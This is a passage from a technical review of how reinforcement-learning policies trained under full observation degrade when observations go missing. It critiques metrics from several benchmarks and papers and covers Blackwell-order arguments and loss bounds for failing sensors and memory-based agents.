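The correction matters for positive scores too. If a policy drops from 1,000 points to 600 in a game where random play earns 600, its plain retention is 60%, but its floor-adjusted retention is 0% because it has lost its whole advantage over chance. Floor-adjusted retention is negative if the policy does worse than chance, which can happen when it responds to a black screen by moving the paddle to a corner and keeping it there.

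The floor needs careful measurement because retention depends heavily on it. In the example with negative scores, a floor of −16 would give a retention of 14%, and a floor of −24 would give 45%. When a policy barely beats random play at full observation, the denominator is close to zero, so the percentage is unstable. A plot of the raw scores is then more informative.

### The area under the curve

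To compare whole curves, a researcher can average retention over a range of observability levels. This is the normalized area under the degradation curve:

$$A = \frac{1}{(1 - q_{\min})\, J(\pi_1, 1)} \int_{q_{\min}}^{1} J(\pi_1, q)\, dq$$

A policy that loses nothing has an area of 1. Rodić uses the same measure with the noise level in place of q. The thesis also gives a version that sums over separate noise levels, but an extra factor in the formula would give a policy that lost nothing an area of 0.1. Since the thesis reports an area of 0.80 for one variant, Rodić presumably calculated the areas another way.

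On CartPole, the standard feed-forward agent averaged nearly 500 points without noise and about 160 at the highest noise level. The recurrent agent scored roughly 270 without noise, 229 points below the standard agent, and roughly 290 at the highest noise level, 132 points above it. Of the four variants, the recurrent agent had the largest normalized area and the standard agent had the smallest.

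The raw scores give a different ranking. Averaging the differences Rodić reports between these two agents at each noise level puts the standard agent about 99 points ahead. Dividing by the starting score favored the recurrent agent because its starting score was lower. The standard agent scored higher at noise levels up to 0.3 and the recurrent agent scored higher at 0.4 and 0.5, so someone choosing a controller would need to know how much noise to expect.

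The thesis is also inconsistent about which variant has the largest area. In the results, the recurrent agent has the largest area on CartPole, and a recurrent agent trained with noise has the largest on the driving task. In the conclusion, Rodić writes that a feed-forward agent trained with noise has the largest area in both tasks. The scores at each noise level are a safer basis for comparison than the summary.

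Even when the calculation is sound, the area under the retention curve can't show whether degradation is graceful. If a policy's retention falls in a straight line from 100% at q = 1 to zero at q = 0, the area is 0.5. The area is also 0.5 if retention stays at 100% down to q = 0.5 and then drops to zero. The area also depends on the range of q. Over the upper half alone, the normalized areas for these two policies would be 0.75 and 1.

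### Reference lines

A degradation curve on its own doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable. For that, the researcher needs the scores of agents trained at each observability level, J(π_q, q). These matched scores split the fall into two parts:

$$J(\pi_1, 1) - J(\pi_1, q) = \big[J(\pi_1, 1) - J(\pi_q, q)\big] + \big[J(\pi_q, q) - J(\pi_1, q)\big]$$

The loss of performance can be split into two parts. The first is what an agent loses even after training with missing observations, and the second is the additional loss from never having trained with them. Suppose a policy trained under full observation scores 100 when it sees every screen and 30 when half the screens are hidden, while an agent trained with half the screens hidden scores 80 in the same test. Of the 70 points lost, 20 belong to the first part and 50 to the second. Further training with hidden screens could plausibly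 recover those 50.

The split is reliable only if the policies behind the matched scores were trained well. In *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, agents trained without force readings, or without mass and inertia, scored higher than a baseline trained with every reading. These agents also had help from an encoder that the baseline lacked. Removing information can't improve the best possible policy, so a negative first bracket must come from differences in learning or network design.

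A random policy supplies the second reference line. It ignores its input, so its score is the same at every q.

The third line comes from a blind policy, trained at q = 0 so that it sees no observations. It can still learn which actions usually earn reward. For example, a driver that never turns the wheel might collect much of the available reward on a mostly straight road. If the blind policy scores nearly as much as the policy under test, a flat degradation curve shows only that the task hardly requires observations.

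A blind policy should also receive the current time step if the agent under test can keep track of time. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy et al., 2023), a benchmark of partially observable tasks, includes a memoryless network that receives the time step with each observation, so it can change its behaviour over an episode without remembering anything. Removing the observations but keeping the time step would give a suitable blind baseline.

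The frozen policy's score at q = 0 can't replace the blind agent's score, because the blind agent has learned to act without input, while the frozen policy is reacting to an input it never received in training. If the frozen policy scores lower than the blind agent, its response to missing observations is harming its performance.

### Tasks in which memory helps

Flat curves can also mislead when the task needs observations but no memory of them. Morad and colleagues found that, on some maze tasks, memoryless agents were competitive with agents that had memory. An agent can explore many mazes by following a wall, without any record of where it has been. On such a task, a comparison of recurrent and memoryless policies is weak evidence of how well either handles missing information.

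Tao and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, POBAX, from tasks they call memory-improvable. In these tasks, agents with more state information outperform agents with less when the learning algorithm, network size and other factors are roughly equal. The lower and higher scores serve as a floor and a ceiling for a memory agent.

The board game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid, illustrates three levels of observation. At the lowest, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. At the next, it sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is equivalent to perfect memory. At the highest, it sees the ships themselves. With a good memory, an agent at the lowest level should perform as well as one at the middle level, but no memory can reveal a ship that the agent has never hit. The middle level is therefore a fairer ceiling on performance than the highest,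 which is an upper bound that is often out of reach.

The ceilings in POBAX differ by task. For Battleship, the ceiling is the average score of a policy that acts optimally on its beliefs about the ships. For Crafter with its inventory cropped out, it is the score of a transformer trained with the inventory visible. In the T-Maze, an agent learns at the start of a corridor which way to turn at the end. The ceiling there is the best possible return, which is 4γⁿ⁺¹ for a corridor of length n.

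Tao and colleagues tested three learning methods that use memory, two with recurrent networks and one with a transformer. On every task in the benchmark, all three scored higher than the memoryless agent and lower than the agent with more information. They left out one maze because it was too difficult for all three methods. Had they included it, a failure to explore the maze could have been mistaken for a failure of memory.

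Training settings can create or hide the gap between floor and ceiling. Tao and colleagues trained on 64 and 256 simultaneous copies of a maze, keeping the total number of training steps the same, and generally got better results with more copies. Wider networks scored higher on a simulated walking task with velocity-only observations, though the gains shrank as the width grew. The benchmark therefore comes with recommended settings for each task, which should be the same for every method.

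POBAX agents train and test with the same kind of observation, so their scores don't measure transfer from full to partial observation. The benchmark can still help experimenters choose a task. If a task's floor and ceiling scores coincide, they can't expect a full-to-partial test on it to reveal anything about memory.

### Paired tasks and the Observability Gap

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, ICML 2026) takes controlled comparison further with a benchmark of ten small video games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version. The two versions have the same rules, rewards and underlying dynamics, and differ only in what appears on the screen. With three difficulty levels and two screen sizes, the benchmark has 120 environments.

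| Game | Full version | Partial version |
|---|---|---|
| BattleShip | All hit and miss markers stay visible | Only the marker under the cursor is visible |
| Navigator | Treasure and explosives stay visible | They appear only at the first step |
| Skittles | All falling blocks are visible | Each block has a 50% chance of appearing at each step |
| Breakout | The ball has a tail that shows its velocity | The tail is gone, and the ball disappears on its way down |
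| CartPole | Cart and pole are visible | After the first step, only arrows for their velocities remain |
| Tetris | Landed blocks stay visible | Blocks disappear once they land |

Wang and colleagues designed the partial versions so that an agent that remembered everything could reconstruct the full version, which would make the best achievable score the same in both. Five human participants averaged 0.94 in both versions on the easy and medium levels of Navigator, which provides some support for this. In Skittles the best scores are only approximately equal, because a block may appear too late for the agent to avoid it. Each block has eleven chances to appear before it reaches the agent and is almost certain to appear at least once.

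The researchers define two measures. Let M be the full version of a task, P the partial version, π a policy and f its memory. The Observability Gap is

$$\text{Gap} = J(f, \pi, M) - J(f, \pi, P)$$

and the Memory Bias is

$$\text{Bias} = J(f, \pi, M) - J(\pi, M)$$

where J(π, M) is the score of an agent without memory. Because memory has nothing useful to add in the full version, the Bias captures its side effects, such as a network that is harder to train or has more parameters. All seven kinds of memory in the study had a negative average Bias.

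The two measures combine into an identity:

$$J(f, \pi, P) = J(\pi, M) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$$

Wang and colleagues compare two recurrent designs, the Gated Delta Network (GDN) and the MinGRU, to show that designs with similar returns can differ in other ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, GDN averaged 0.469 on the partially observed tasks and MinGRU 0.471. But GDN's Gap was 0.090 smaller, and its Bias was 0.091 more negative. They conclude that GDN is better at recovering the hidden state but has stronger side effects.

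The memoryless score is the same for both designs, and their scores on the partial tasks are almost equal, so the identity implies that any difference in Gap comes with a nearly equal difference in Bias. Both differences reflect GDN's score on the full tasks, which was about 0.09 lower. GDN may have recovered hidden states well but been held back by other problems, as Wang and colleagues think, or it may have learned less from the full tasks and so had less to lose.

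A small Gap is informative only if the agent has first learned the full task. On medium Navigator, where returns can be negative, GDN averaged −0.42 in the full version and −0.29 in the partial one, a Gap of −0.13. MinGRU averaged 0.74 and 0.25, a Gap of 0.49. GDN had the smaller Gap, but MinGRU performed far better in both versions.

The Gap measures transfer only if both scores come from the same trained policy. Wang and colleagues appear to have trained a separate policy for each version of a game, although their formula uses the same f and π for both scores, which could mean one policy tested on both versions. They call (π, f) an "agent configuration" and say that they trained policies across all environment configurations, which include both versions of each game. They don't state that each score comes from separate training, but their results fit that reading. On easy CartPole, one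 recurrent design averaged 0.99 both with the cart and pole visible and with them hidden. A policy trained only with them visible would probably score lower when they were hidden.

In the notation for training and test conditions, with q here standing for the partial version of a game, the Gap is therefore most likely

$$J(\pi_1, 1) - J(\pi_q, q)$$

The Observability Gap measures only the loss that remains after a policy has trained under partial observation. It leaves out the added loss when a policy encounters missing observations for the first time during testing. An agent design could therefore have an Observability Gap of zero and still produce policies that fail completely when trained under full observation and tested under partial observation.

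Wang and colleagues report no test of policies trained on the full version of a game and tested on the partial version, but their paired tasks would suit one well. Both versions of every game use the same screen format and the same five actions, so a policy trained on one can play the other without modification. The environment can also switch versions in the middle of an episode. An experimenter could therefore train a policy on the full version, freeze it, and show it the full screen with probability q at each step and the partial screen otherwise. Varying q would produce a degradation curve for each pair.

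## Why does performance fall, and how steep can the fall be?

A policy trained under full observation can lose return at observability level q for two reasons. The hidden observations may contain information that no policy could do without, and the policy may respond badly to input it never met in training. Comparing it with an agent trained at level q separates these causes only roughly, because training rarely finds the best policy. An exact split needs J\*(q), the highest expected return that any policy could reach at level q if it could use its whole history:

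$$J(\pi_1,1)-J(\pi_1,q)=\underbrace{\big[J^*(1)-J^*(q)\big]}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{\big[J^*(q)-J(\pi_1,q)\big]-\big[J^*(1)-J(\pi_1,1)\big]}_{\text{unfamiliar input}}$$

The missing-information loss is the drop in the best possible return. The unfamiliar-input loss is whatever the frozen policy loses beyond that. If π₁ was the best policy at full observation, J\*(1) − J(π₁, 1) is zero, and the unfamiliar-input loss is J\*(q) − J(π₁, q). A weak policy can have a negative unfamiliar-input loss because its return starts low and may fall less than the best possible return does. Random play, for example, earns the same return at every q, even on a task where the best possible return falls a lot.

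The label "unfamiliar input" is slightly too narrow when the policy has a short memory. A network that receives four screens can't use anything older, so at low q it loses points that training with flicker would not recover. The split counts those points as unfamiliar input too, because J\*(q) is the score of a policy with unlimited memory.

Researchers usually can't compute J\*(q) for an Atari game or a simulated robot, but they can train an agent at level q and use its score, J(π_q, q), as a lower bound. If that agent outscores the frozen policy by 50 points at level q, the frozen policy is at least 50 points below J\*(q).

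### Complete and incomplete stacks

The standard DQN, which takes four screens, shows how input can become unfamiliar well before it becomes uninformative. In Pong, a network needs about two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity. When each screen is visible with probability q, a stack of four contains at least two visible screens with probability

$$1-(1-q)^4-4q(1-q)^3$$

A network trained on full screens, however, has only ever received complete stacks, and a stack is complete with probability q⁴.

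| Observability level | At least two screens visible | All four visible | At least two visible, but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 65.6% | 34.0% |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 24.0% | 67.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.75% | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 34.8% | 0.8% | 34.0% |

At q = 0.9, almost every stack still contains at least two visible screens, but about a third are incomplete and therefore unlike any the network received in training. At q = 0.5, nearly 94% are incomplete. Close to full observation, the share of incomplete stacks is roughly 4(1 − q), while the share with fewer than two visible screens is roughly 4(1 − q)³. Hiding twice as many screens therefore roughly doubles the first share and multiplies the second, which starts out tiny, by about eight. If the network handles incomplete stacks badly, its performance will start to fall as soon as screens are hidden,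 long before the game becomes much harder for a well-prepared player.

Two visible screens are only a rough proxy for knowing the velocity. If the ball bounced between them, a straight line through its two positions gives the wrong direction. If both screens are at the old end of the stack, they show how the ball was moving but not exactly where it is now. An object can also be missing from a visible screen. Some objects flicker in the original Asteroids and Double Dunk, which is partly why Hausknecht and Stone chose those games. An agent may also not need two visible screens. One screen that shows the ball next to the paddle may be enough to choose a move, and an agent with a longer memory may know the velocity from screens that have left the stack.

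An unfamiliar stack does not necessarily produce a bad action either. A filter that detects motion combines the same patch from several screens, so a black screen removes part of its input and may make it respond as if the ball had just appeared. Later layers may or may not correct for this, since training at q = 1 did not include such inputs. Hausknecht and Stone note that, in general, a Q-value estimated from an observation instead of the state can be arbitrarily wrong.

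### Why more information can't hurt the best policy

The missing-information loss is never negative. The reason comes from the statistical theory of comparing experiments, where an experiment is anything that produces a signal about an unknown state. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a statistician with A can attain any expected losses attainable with B.

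Blackwell proved that A is more informative whenever the statistician can use its result to fake a result of B. As Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, write the condition, there must be a rule γ such that

$$g(y\mid\theta)=\sum_x \gamma(y\mid x)\,f(x\mid\theta)$$

for every state θ and signal y. Here f(x | θ) is the probability that A gives the signal x in state θ, and g(y | θ) is the probability that B gives the signal y. The rule γ turns x into a fake y, possibly with the help of a random draw, and it can't depend on θ because the statistician doesn't know the state. Having drawn a fake y, the statistician does whatever they would have done with a real one, and the results are equally good on average.

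In 1951, Blackwell proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved the equivalence for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell gave a new proof without that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

In flickering Pong, an agent that sees each screen with probability q = 0.9 can imitate q = 0.5 by ignoring each visible screen with probability 4/9, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. If it then follows the best policy for q = 0.5, it earns J\*(0.5) on average, so J\*(0.9) must be at least as high. The same argument works for any two levels of q. The agent must remember which screens it has ignored so that its simulated history stays consistent from step to step.

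Blackwell's original theorem concerns a single decision, while Pong requires a long series of them. The theorem is easy to extend to flicker because each screen is hidden at random, independently of the state and the agent's actions. Renou and Venel study harder cases where the state changes over time or the agent's decisions affect what it learns later. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses Blackwell's ordering to compare the optimal cumulative costs of POMDPs with different observation distributions.

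All of these results concern agents that make the best use of what they receive. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) states that the better channel gives at least as much expected utility if the agent uses the optimal decision rule for that channel. A frozen policy does not meet this condition because it keeps the rule it learned at its training level of observation. Extra screens can then lower its score, as they did for the ten-screen DQN trained on Flickering Pong. Blacking out half the screens of ordinary Pong before they reached that DQN would have restored its training conditions and its training-level score.

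A policy's response to unfamiliar input can even reverse the order of two signals. In an example from Renou and Venel, one signal reveals which of two states is the true one half the time and is otherwise blank. The other signal always names a state, but it names the right one with probability 7/12. The signal with blanks is more informative. To imitate the noisy signal, an agent that sees the true state names it with probability 2/3 and names the other state otherwise, and an agent that sees a blank tosses a coin. Its reports are then right with probability

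$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{7}{12}$$

The best policy should therefore do better with the signal that has blanks than with the noisy one in every task. A policy trained on perfect signals might still do better with the noisy one, because blanks, unlike noisy reports, don't look like normal input.

### When missing information is costly

Partial observation doesn't always lower the best possible return. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) attributes the unavoidable loss to cases where several states fit the same observation history but have no optimal action in common. If the ball in Pong could be in either of two places, and the paddle should move up in both cases, the agent loses nothing by not knowing where the ball is.

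Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, bound the best policy's loss when each state reaches the agent after a delay. A run of black screens has a similar effect, since after k of them the agent's newest information is k steps old. One term in their bound compares the reward of an agent that learns the state before acting with the reward of an agent that has only a belief b:

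$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[\max_a r(s,a)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose two states are equally likely, each has a different correct action, and a correct action earns 1. An agent that knows the state earns 1, and one that has to guess earns 0.5 on average, so the term is 0.5. Another term in the bound measures how differently the best delayed and undelayed policies move through the task. When the task has no randomness, both terms are zero, because the agent can work out the present state from an old one and its actions since then. Most of the ball's flight in Pong is predictable in this way, so an ideal player should cope well with short gaps in observation.

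But even the best policy can lose a lot from one extra step of delay. Chen and colleagues construct a task that starts in one of two states and stays there until the only step that gives a reward, when the correct action depends on the state. With a delay of d steps, the agent learns the state just in time and loses nothing. With a delay of d + 1 steps, the information arrives too late for any policy to use, so the agent has to guess and loses half the reward on average.

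In the same task, the loss depends strongly on how long outages last. Suppose the state stays fixed for four steps, including the rewarded step. With independent flicker at q = 0.5, the agent misses all four observations one time in 16, so the best policy loses about 3% of the reward. If the sensor instead fails for whole episodes at the same q, half the episodes are affected and the best policy loses 25%.

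### Retraining a humanoid without some of its sensors

*Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* tests how much missing information retraining can make up for. In the simulated task, a two-legged robot earns reward for staying upright and walking forward. Its full observation has 348 numbers: 22 positions, 101 velocities, 130 values for the mass and inertia of its body parts, and 95 forces. The researchers kept the positions, permanently removed one or two of the other groups, and trained agents from scratch with five seeds per setting. The agents used an encoder that processes a fixed number of past observations in parallel. The table shows the average reward over the last quarter of training.

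| Removed | Numbers left | 1 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 247 (71%) | 3,658 | 4,573 |
| Mass and inertia | 218 (63%) | 4,248 | 4,387 |
| Force | 253 (73%) | 5,017 | 5,776 |
| Velocity, mass and inertia | 117 (34%) | 975 | 2,978 |
| Velocity and force | 152 (44%) | 1,382 | 1,309 |
| Mass, inertia and force | 123 (35%) | 4,537 | 5,176 |

For comparison, the researchers trained TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on all 348 numbers for one million steps. It scored 4,092, but this is a poor estimate of the best possible score because the TD3 agent had no history encoder and trained for only a third as long as the best agents in the table. The paper reports no run of the new method with every reading available.

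Blackwell's argument gives a better reference point. An agent with all 348 numbers could ignore the forces, so the best full-observation score must be at least the 5,776 that agents reached without them, leaving aside the noise in that average. Agents without velocities reached 79% of 5,776 after three million steps. Agents without velocities, masses and inertia reached 52%, and those without velocities and forces reached 23%. The true percentages would be lower if a well-trained agent with every reading could score more than 5,776.

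The same reasoning shows weak training elsewhere in the table. Agents that lacked only mass and inertia readings scored 4,387, while agents that also lacked force readings scored 5,176, even though the first group could have ignored the forces. Some of this difference may be chance, since the paper reports a spread of about 690 around the higher score. The force readings may also have made learning harder by adding 95 inputs of little use. In either case, agents can score higher than 4,387 without mass and inertia readings.

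It is harder to tell why agents failed without velocities and forces. The researchers conclude that positions, masses and inertia don't contain enough information about the robot's motion. The agents didn't improve between one and three million steps, which fits that explanation but would also fit a learning method that had got stuck. Without velocities, two earlier recurrent methods scored only about 1,200 while the new method reached 3,658 on the same observations, so a low score from one method is weak evidence that the information is missing.

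The share of readings left is a poor guide to the loss in performance. The agents with 44% of the readings did worst, while agents with 35% came close to the top. An average over randomly chosen features can hide how damaging it is to lose particular ones. *Admissable* (2026) therefore seeks a single policy that does well in the worst case, in which an adversary picks the most damaging set of up to k features and hides them permanently in every state. In the humanoid study, by contrast, each agent trained with its own set of readings from the start. Its results therefore show only the effect of missing information, and a frozen policy that suddenly lost its velocity readings could do far worse than 79%.

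### A bound for policies with failing sensors

A frozen policy's return can fall steeply as q drops. If an episode lasts 100 steps and a policy fails whenever a single screen goes black, it succeeds with probability q¹⁰⁰, which is 37% at q = 0.99 and less than 0.01% at q = 0.9. Wendland and colleagues argue that a policy's value changes continuously with the missingness probabilities, but a continuous curve can still be very steep. Their argument also compares settings in which the same observations are possible, so it doesn't directly cover the step away from q = 1, where nothing is ever missing.

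Vogt-Lowell and colleagues derive a limit on the loss for sensors that fail at random. In their two-layer failure model, a sensor delivers a reading only when both it and its group are working. The two layers are independent, so the share of time that a sensor delivers readings is the product of their uptimes:

$$q=\frac{p_{\text{recover}}}{p_{\text{fail}}+p_{\text{recover}}}\times\frac{p^{\text{group}}_{\text{recover}}}{p^{\text{group}}_{\text{fail}}+p^{\text{group}}_{\text{recover}}}$$

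In the paper's experiments, a working sensor fails with probability 0.01 per step and a working group with probability 0.55, and both recover with probability 0.9. This gives

$$q=\frac{0.90}{0.91}\times\frac{0.90}{1.45}\approx 0.989\times 0.621\approx 0.614$$

so almost all the downtime comes from the groups. The paper gives 60% as the "effective recovery rate", but its own formula for that rate gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The 60% figure is close to the uptime.

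The bound applies to a memoryless policy that receives a list of readings, with zeros in place of the failed ones. It uses two smoothness constants, L_π and L_Q. If the readings change by a total of D, the policy's distribution of actions moves by at most L_π × D in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. L_Q limits how fast the Q-value changes as the action changes.

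The proof follows the effect of a failed sensor from the reading to the return:

1. Setting reading i to zero changes the input by the size of that reading, |h_i(s)|. The total change is the sum over all failed sensors.
2. The action distribution therefore moves by at most L_π times that sum.
3. The expected Q-value changes by at most L_Q times the movement of the actions. This is the cost, in future return, of choosing one action from incomplete readings.
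4. Sensor i is down for a share 1 − q_i of the time. Averaging the cost and adding it up over all steps, with discounting, gives the limit.

If h̄_i is the average size of reading i, the result is

$$\text{mean loss}\;\le\;\frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-q_i)\,\bar h_i$$

The expected loss of return is the expected sum of the one-step losses along a run with failing sensors. Each one-step loss is calculated as if the sensors work from the next step on, and any later failure adds its own loss. The inequality therefore also bounds the drop from J(π₁, 1) to J(π₁, q).

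The bound is linear in downtime, so halving every sensor's downtime halves it, but the actual performance curve can still be nonlinear and steep. Suppose L_Q L_π Σ h̄_i, which bounds the average loss from choosing one action with every sensor down, equals 5% of the policy's return. At the paper's discount factor of γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the bound is 5(1 − q) times the return. It reaches 100% of the return at q = 0.8, and below that level it doesn't rule out losing the entire return. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues don't report L_π or L_Q for their trained networks, so it isn't known at what q the bound becomes uninformative for them.

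The theorem also limits how far the loss in a single run can exceed the mean. Let ℓ stand for ln(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

$$C_{\max}\left[\frac{4\tau\ell}{3}+\sqrt{\frac{2\tau\ell}{1-\gamma^2}}\,\right]$$

or C_max/(1 − γ), if that is smaller. C_max is L_Q L_π times the sum of the largest possible readings. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the task and the sensors have forgotten how they started. Long outages increase τ, and this is how persistence enters the theorem.

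This part gives little information unless τ is small. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the expression in square brackets reaches 100 when τ is about nine time steps. From there on, the theorem limits the loss to the mean plus 100 C_max, which adds nothing because the loss can't exceed 100 C_max anyway. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest estimating τ from the failure and recovery probabilities, which gives about 1.5 time steps for their settings. However, τ has to cover the robot's movement as well as its sensors, and a stumble may affect a walking robot's movement for much longer than nine time steps.

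### How far the bound can be trusted

The limit on the mean loss assumes that a sensor's failures are independent of the state. This assumption can be wrong even if nothing the robot does makes a sensor fail, because failed sensors affect what the robot does. Suppose a velocity sensor fails and stays off. The robot chooses worse actions and begins to fall, so its velocity rises while the sensor is still off. The missing readings are then larger than average, and the mean loss can exceed the limit.

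The assumption holds if every sensor's status is drawn independently at each step, because the current state then depends only on earlier draws. In the paper's experiments, a failed group stays down for another step only 10% of the time, so failures are unlikely to build up in this way. The problem could be serious with outages of 20 or 200 steps, as in the traffic-signal scenarios.

A simple change removes the need for independence. If B_i is the largest possible size of reading i, a missing reading can never change the input by more than B_i, whatever state the robot is in. As long as sensor i is down with probability 1 − q_i at each step,

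$$\text{mean loss}\;\le\;\frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-q_i)\,B_i$$

This limit is looser, perhaps much looser, but still linear in downtime, so the doubtful assumption affects only how steep the limit is.

Correlations between sensors can change the actual loss even though they don't change the limit. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues point out that correlations don't directly affect the expected degradation, because only each sensor's own uptime enters the mean. This is true of the limit, which adds up the sensors one by one. For example, a robot might have two identical thermometers, each with an uptime of 90%, and need only one of them. If they fail independently, the robot has no temperature reading 1% of the time. If they share a power line and always fail together, it has none 10% of the time. The limit is the same in both cases.

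The theorem also does not cover policies with memory, including the transformer agents that did best in the paper's own experiments. It is straightforward to extend to frame stacking. A missing reading stays in a stack of n observations for n steps, so the same argument gives a limit n times as large for the same L_π. For a recurrent policy, the proof would need another constant for how quickly an error in the internal state fades. Neither extension would account for a policy using its memory to fill in a missing reading, since the proof treats every change in the input as harmful. The agents in the experiments also received flags that mark failed sensors. When a sensor fails, its flag changes by 1, so a bound for those agents would have to add 1 to each h̄_i.

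The theorem doesn't apply to agents like DQN and DRQN, which always pick the action with the highest Q-value. When two actions are almost tied, a tiny change in the input can switch the choice. No finite L_π can bound this jump, so the theorem can't explain the shape of the 2015 Atari curves.

### Earlier bounds for altered observations

Earlier work bounded the loss from observations that are wrong rather than missing. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) consider an adversary that shows the policy a false state, which it must choose from a set B(s) that usually contains states close to the true state s. The task continues from s.

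In the smallest example, which has three states, an adversary reduces the optimal policy's return to zero by showing it the wrong state at every step. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward. A policy that is optimal under full observation can therefore do worse than chance when its observations are altered.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit for any fixed policy:

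$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

V and Ṽ are the policy's expected returns without and with the adversary. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The constant is

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

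where max|R| is the size of the largest possible reward.

This bound requires no assumption about when observations go wrong, because it allows for the worst false state at every step, but its constant α is very large. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if no allowed false state changes the action probabilities by more than about 1%. A black screen would probably change them far more. Total variation also doesn't measure how far apart two actions are. If a deterministic controller applies a very slightly different force, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance used by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues stays small.

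Later work has kept the same framework. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) allows any false state within a distance ε of the true one and measures the largest change in the action distribution separately for each state. Replacing a reading with zero fits this model only if the reading was no larger than ε. Covering the loss of a large reading, or a whole black screen, would require an ε so large that the adversary could show the policy almost any state. Neither paper's model includes the observability level. The adversary can interfere at every step, so a policy that loses one reading in a thousand gets the same guarantee as one that loses half.

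## Does memory make the fall gentler?

The bounds on a frozen policy's loss cover only policies without memory, so we need experiments to show whether memory reduces the loss. In 2015, a recurrent Atari agent kept more of its score than a frame-stacking agent when both first encountered flicker. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting rankings of memory designs, but they mostly test agents trained with missing observations, so their results may not apply to policies trained under full observation.

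### Simulated robots with failing sensors

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared memory designs on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). They trained each agent with PPO for one million steps, using eight seeds, and divided each robot's sensors into three groups that could fail. With their settings, each sensor works about 61% of the time.

| Agent | Use of past observations | Result with failing sensors |
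|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | None | Largest drops on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d |
| GRU, LRU, LinOSS | Carries an internal state | Rarely better than the feed-forward network, and often more very low scores |
| Gated Transformer-XL | Attends to stored results from earlier steps | Similar to the recurrent agents |
| UniTS | Attends to each sensor's history separately | Poor in every setting |
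| Plain transformer | Attends to all recent observations together | Highest median on all four robots |

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. LRU and LinOSS are state-space models, which update their internal state by a linear rule. The plain transformer turns each recent observation into a vector h_i and combines the vectors into one:

$$z=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{w\cdot h_i+b}}{\sum_j e^{w\cdot h_j+b}}$$

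Training adjusts w and b, so the network can learn to give little weight to observations with many missing readings.

When all sensors worked, the feed-forward network often scored highest, because a single observation contains nearly everything these robots need. Its large drops may partly reflect that high starting point. The medians appear only in charts, so readers can't calculate precisely what fraction of its score each agent kept. The confidence intervals come from pooled episodes, so they may be too narrow.

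Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained every kind of agent twice, once with working sensors and once with failing ones. They don't state which policies they evaluated under failure, but they report no test of a policy trained with working sensors and then run with failing ones. The experiment is therefore most likely a matched test, and the drop in score is J(π₁, 1) − J(π_q, q). The paper's theorem bounds a different quantity, the loss of a single policy when its sensors start to fail, so the experiments don't check the theorem.

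The outages were also short. With a 90% chance of recovery at each step, a group's outages last about 1.1 steps on average, and a stack of three consecutive observations would contain at least one reading from a given sensor 99.3% of the time. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested neither a frame-stacking agent nor a feed-forward agent that reuses each sensor's last reading. Either might have recovered much of the loss, so a transformer may not be necessary for this task.

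### Why the recurrent agents may have done badly

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' explanation is that recurrent networks rely on regular input. Missing readings disturb the internal state, and the network can't go back to an earlier observation to repair it. A transformer can attend directly to an observation from before the gap. This is plausible, but the agents differed in other ways too. The recurrent agents had four layers, while the transformers had two. The plain transformer was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and might make it less dependent on any one input. Dropout isn't enough on its own, though, since UniTS also used it and did badly.

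The performance of recurrent agents also depends on their design. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) carefully designed a recurrent agent that outperformed specialized methods on 18 of 21 tasks. They found that it learned better when the policy and the network that estimates its future return had separate recurrent layers, and that sharing a layer increased the size of the gradients.

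The agents in the sensor-failure study, including the successful transformer, share one set of features between the policy and the return estimate. Sharing could therefore explain the ranking only if it harmed the recurrent agents more than the transformer. Ni and colleagues also worked with algorithms that, unlike PPO, learn from stored experience.

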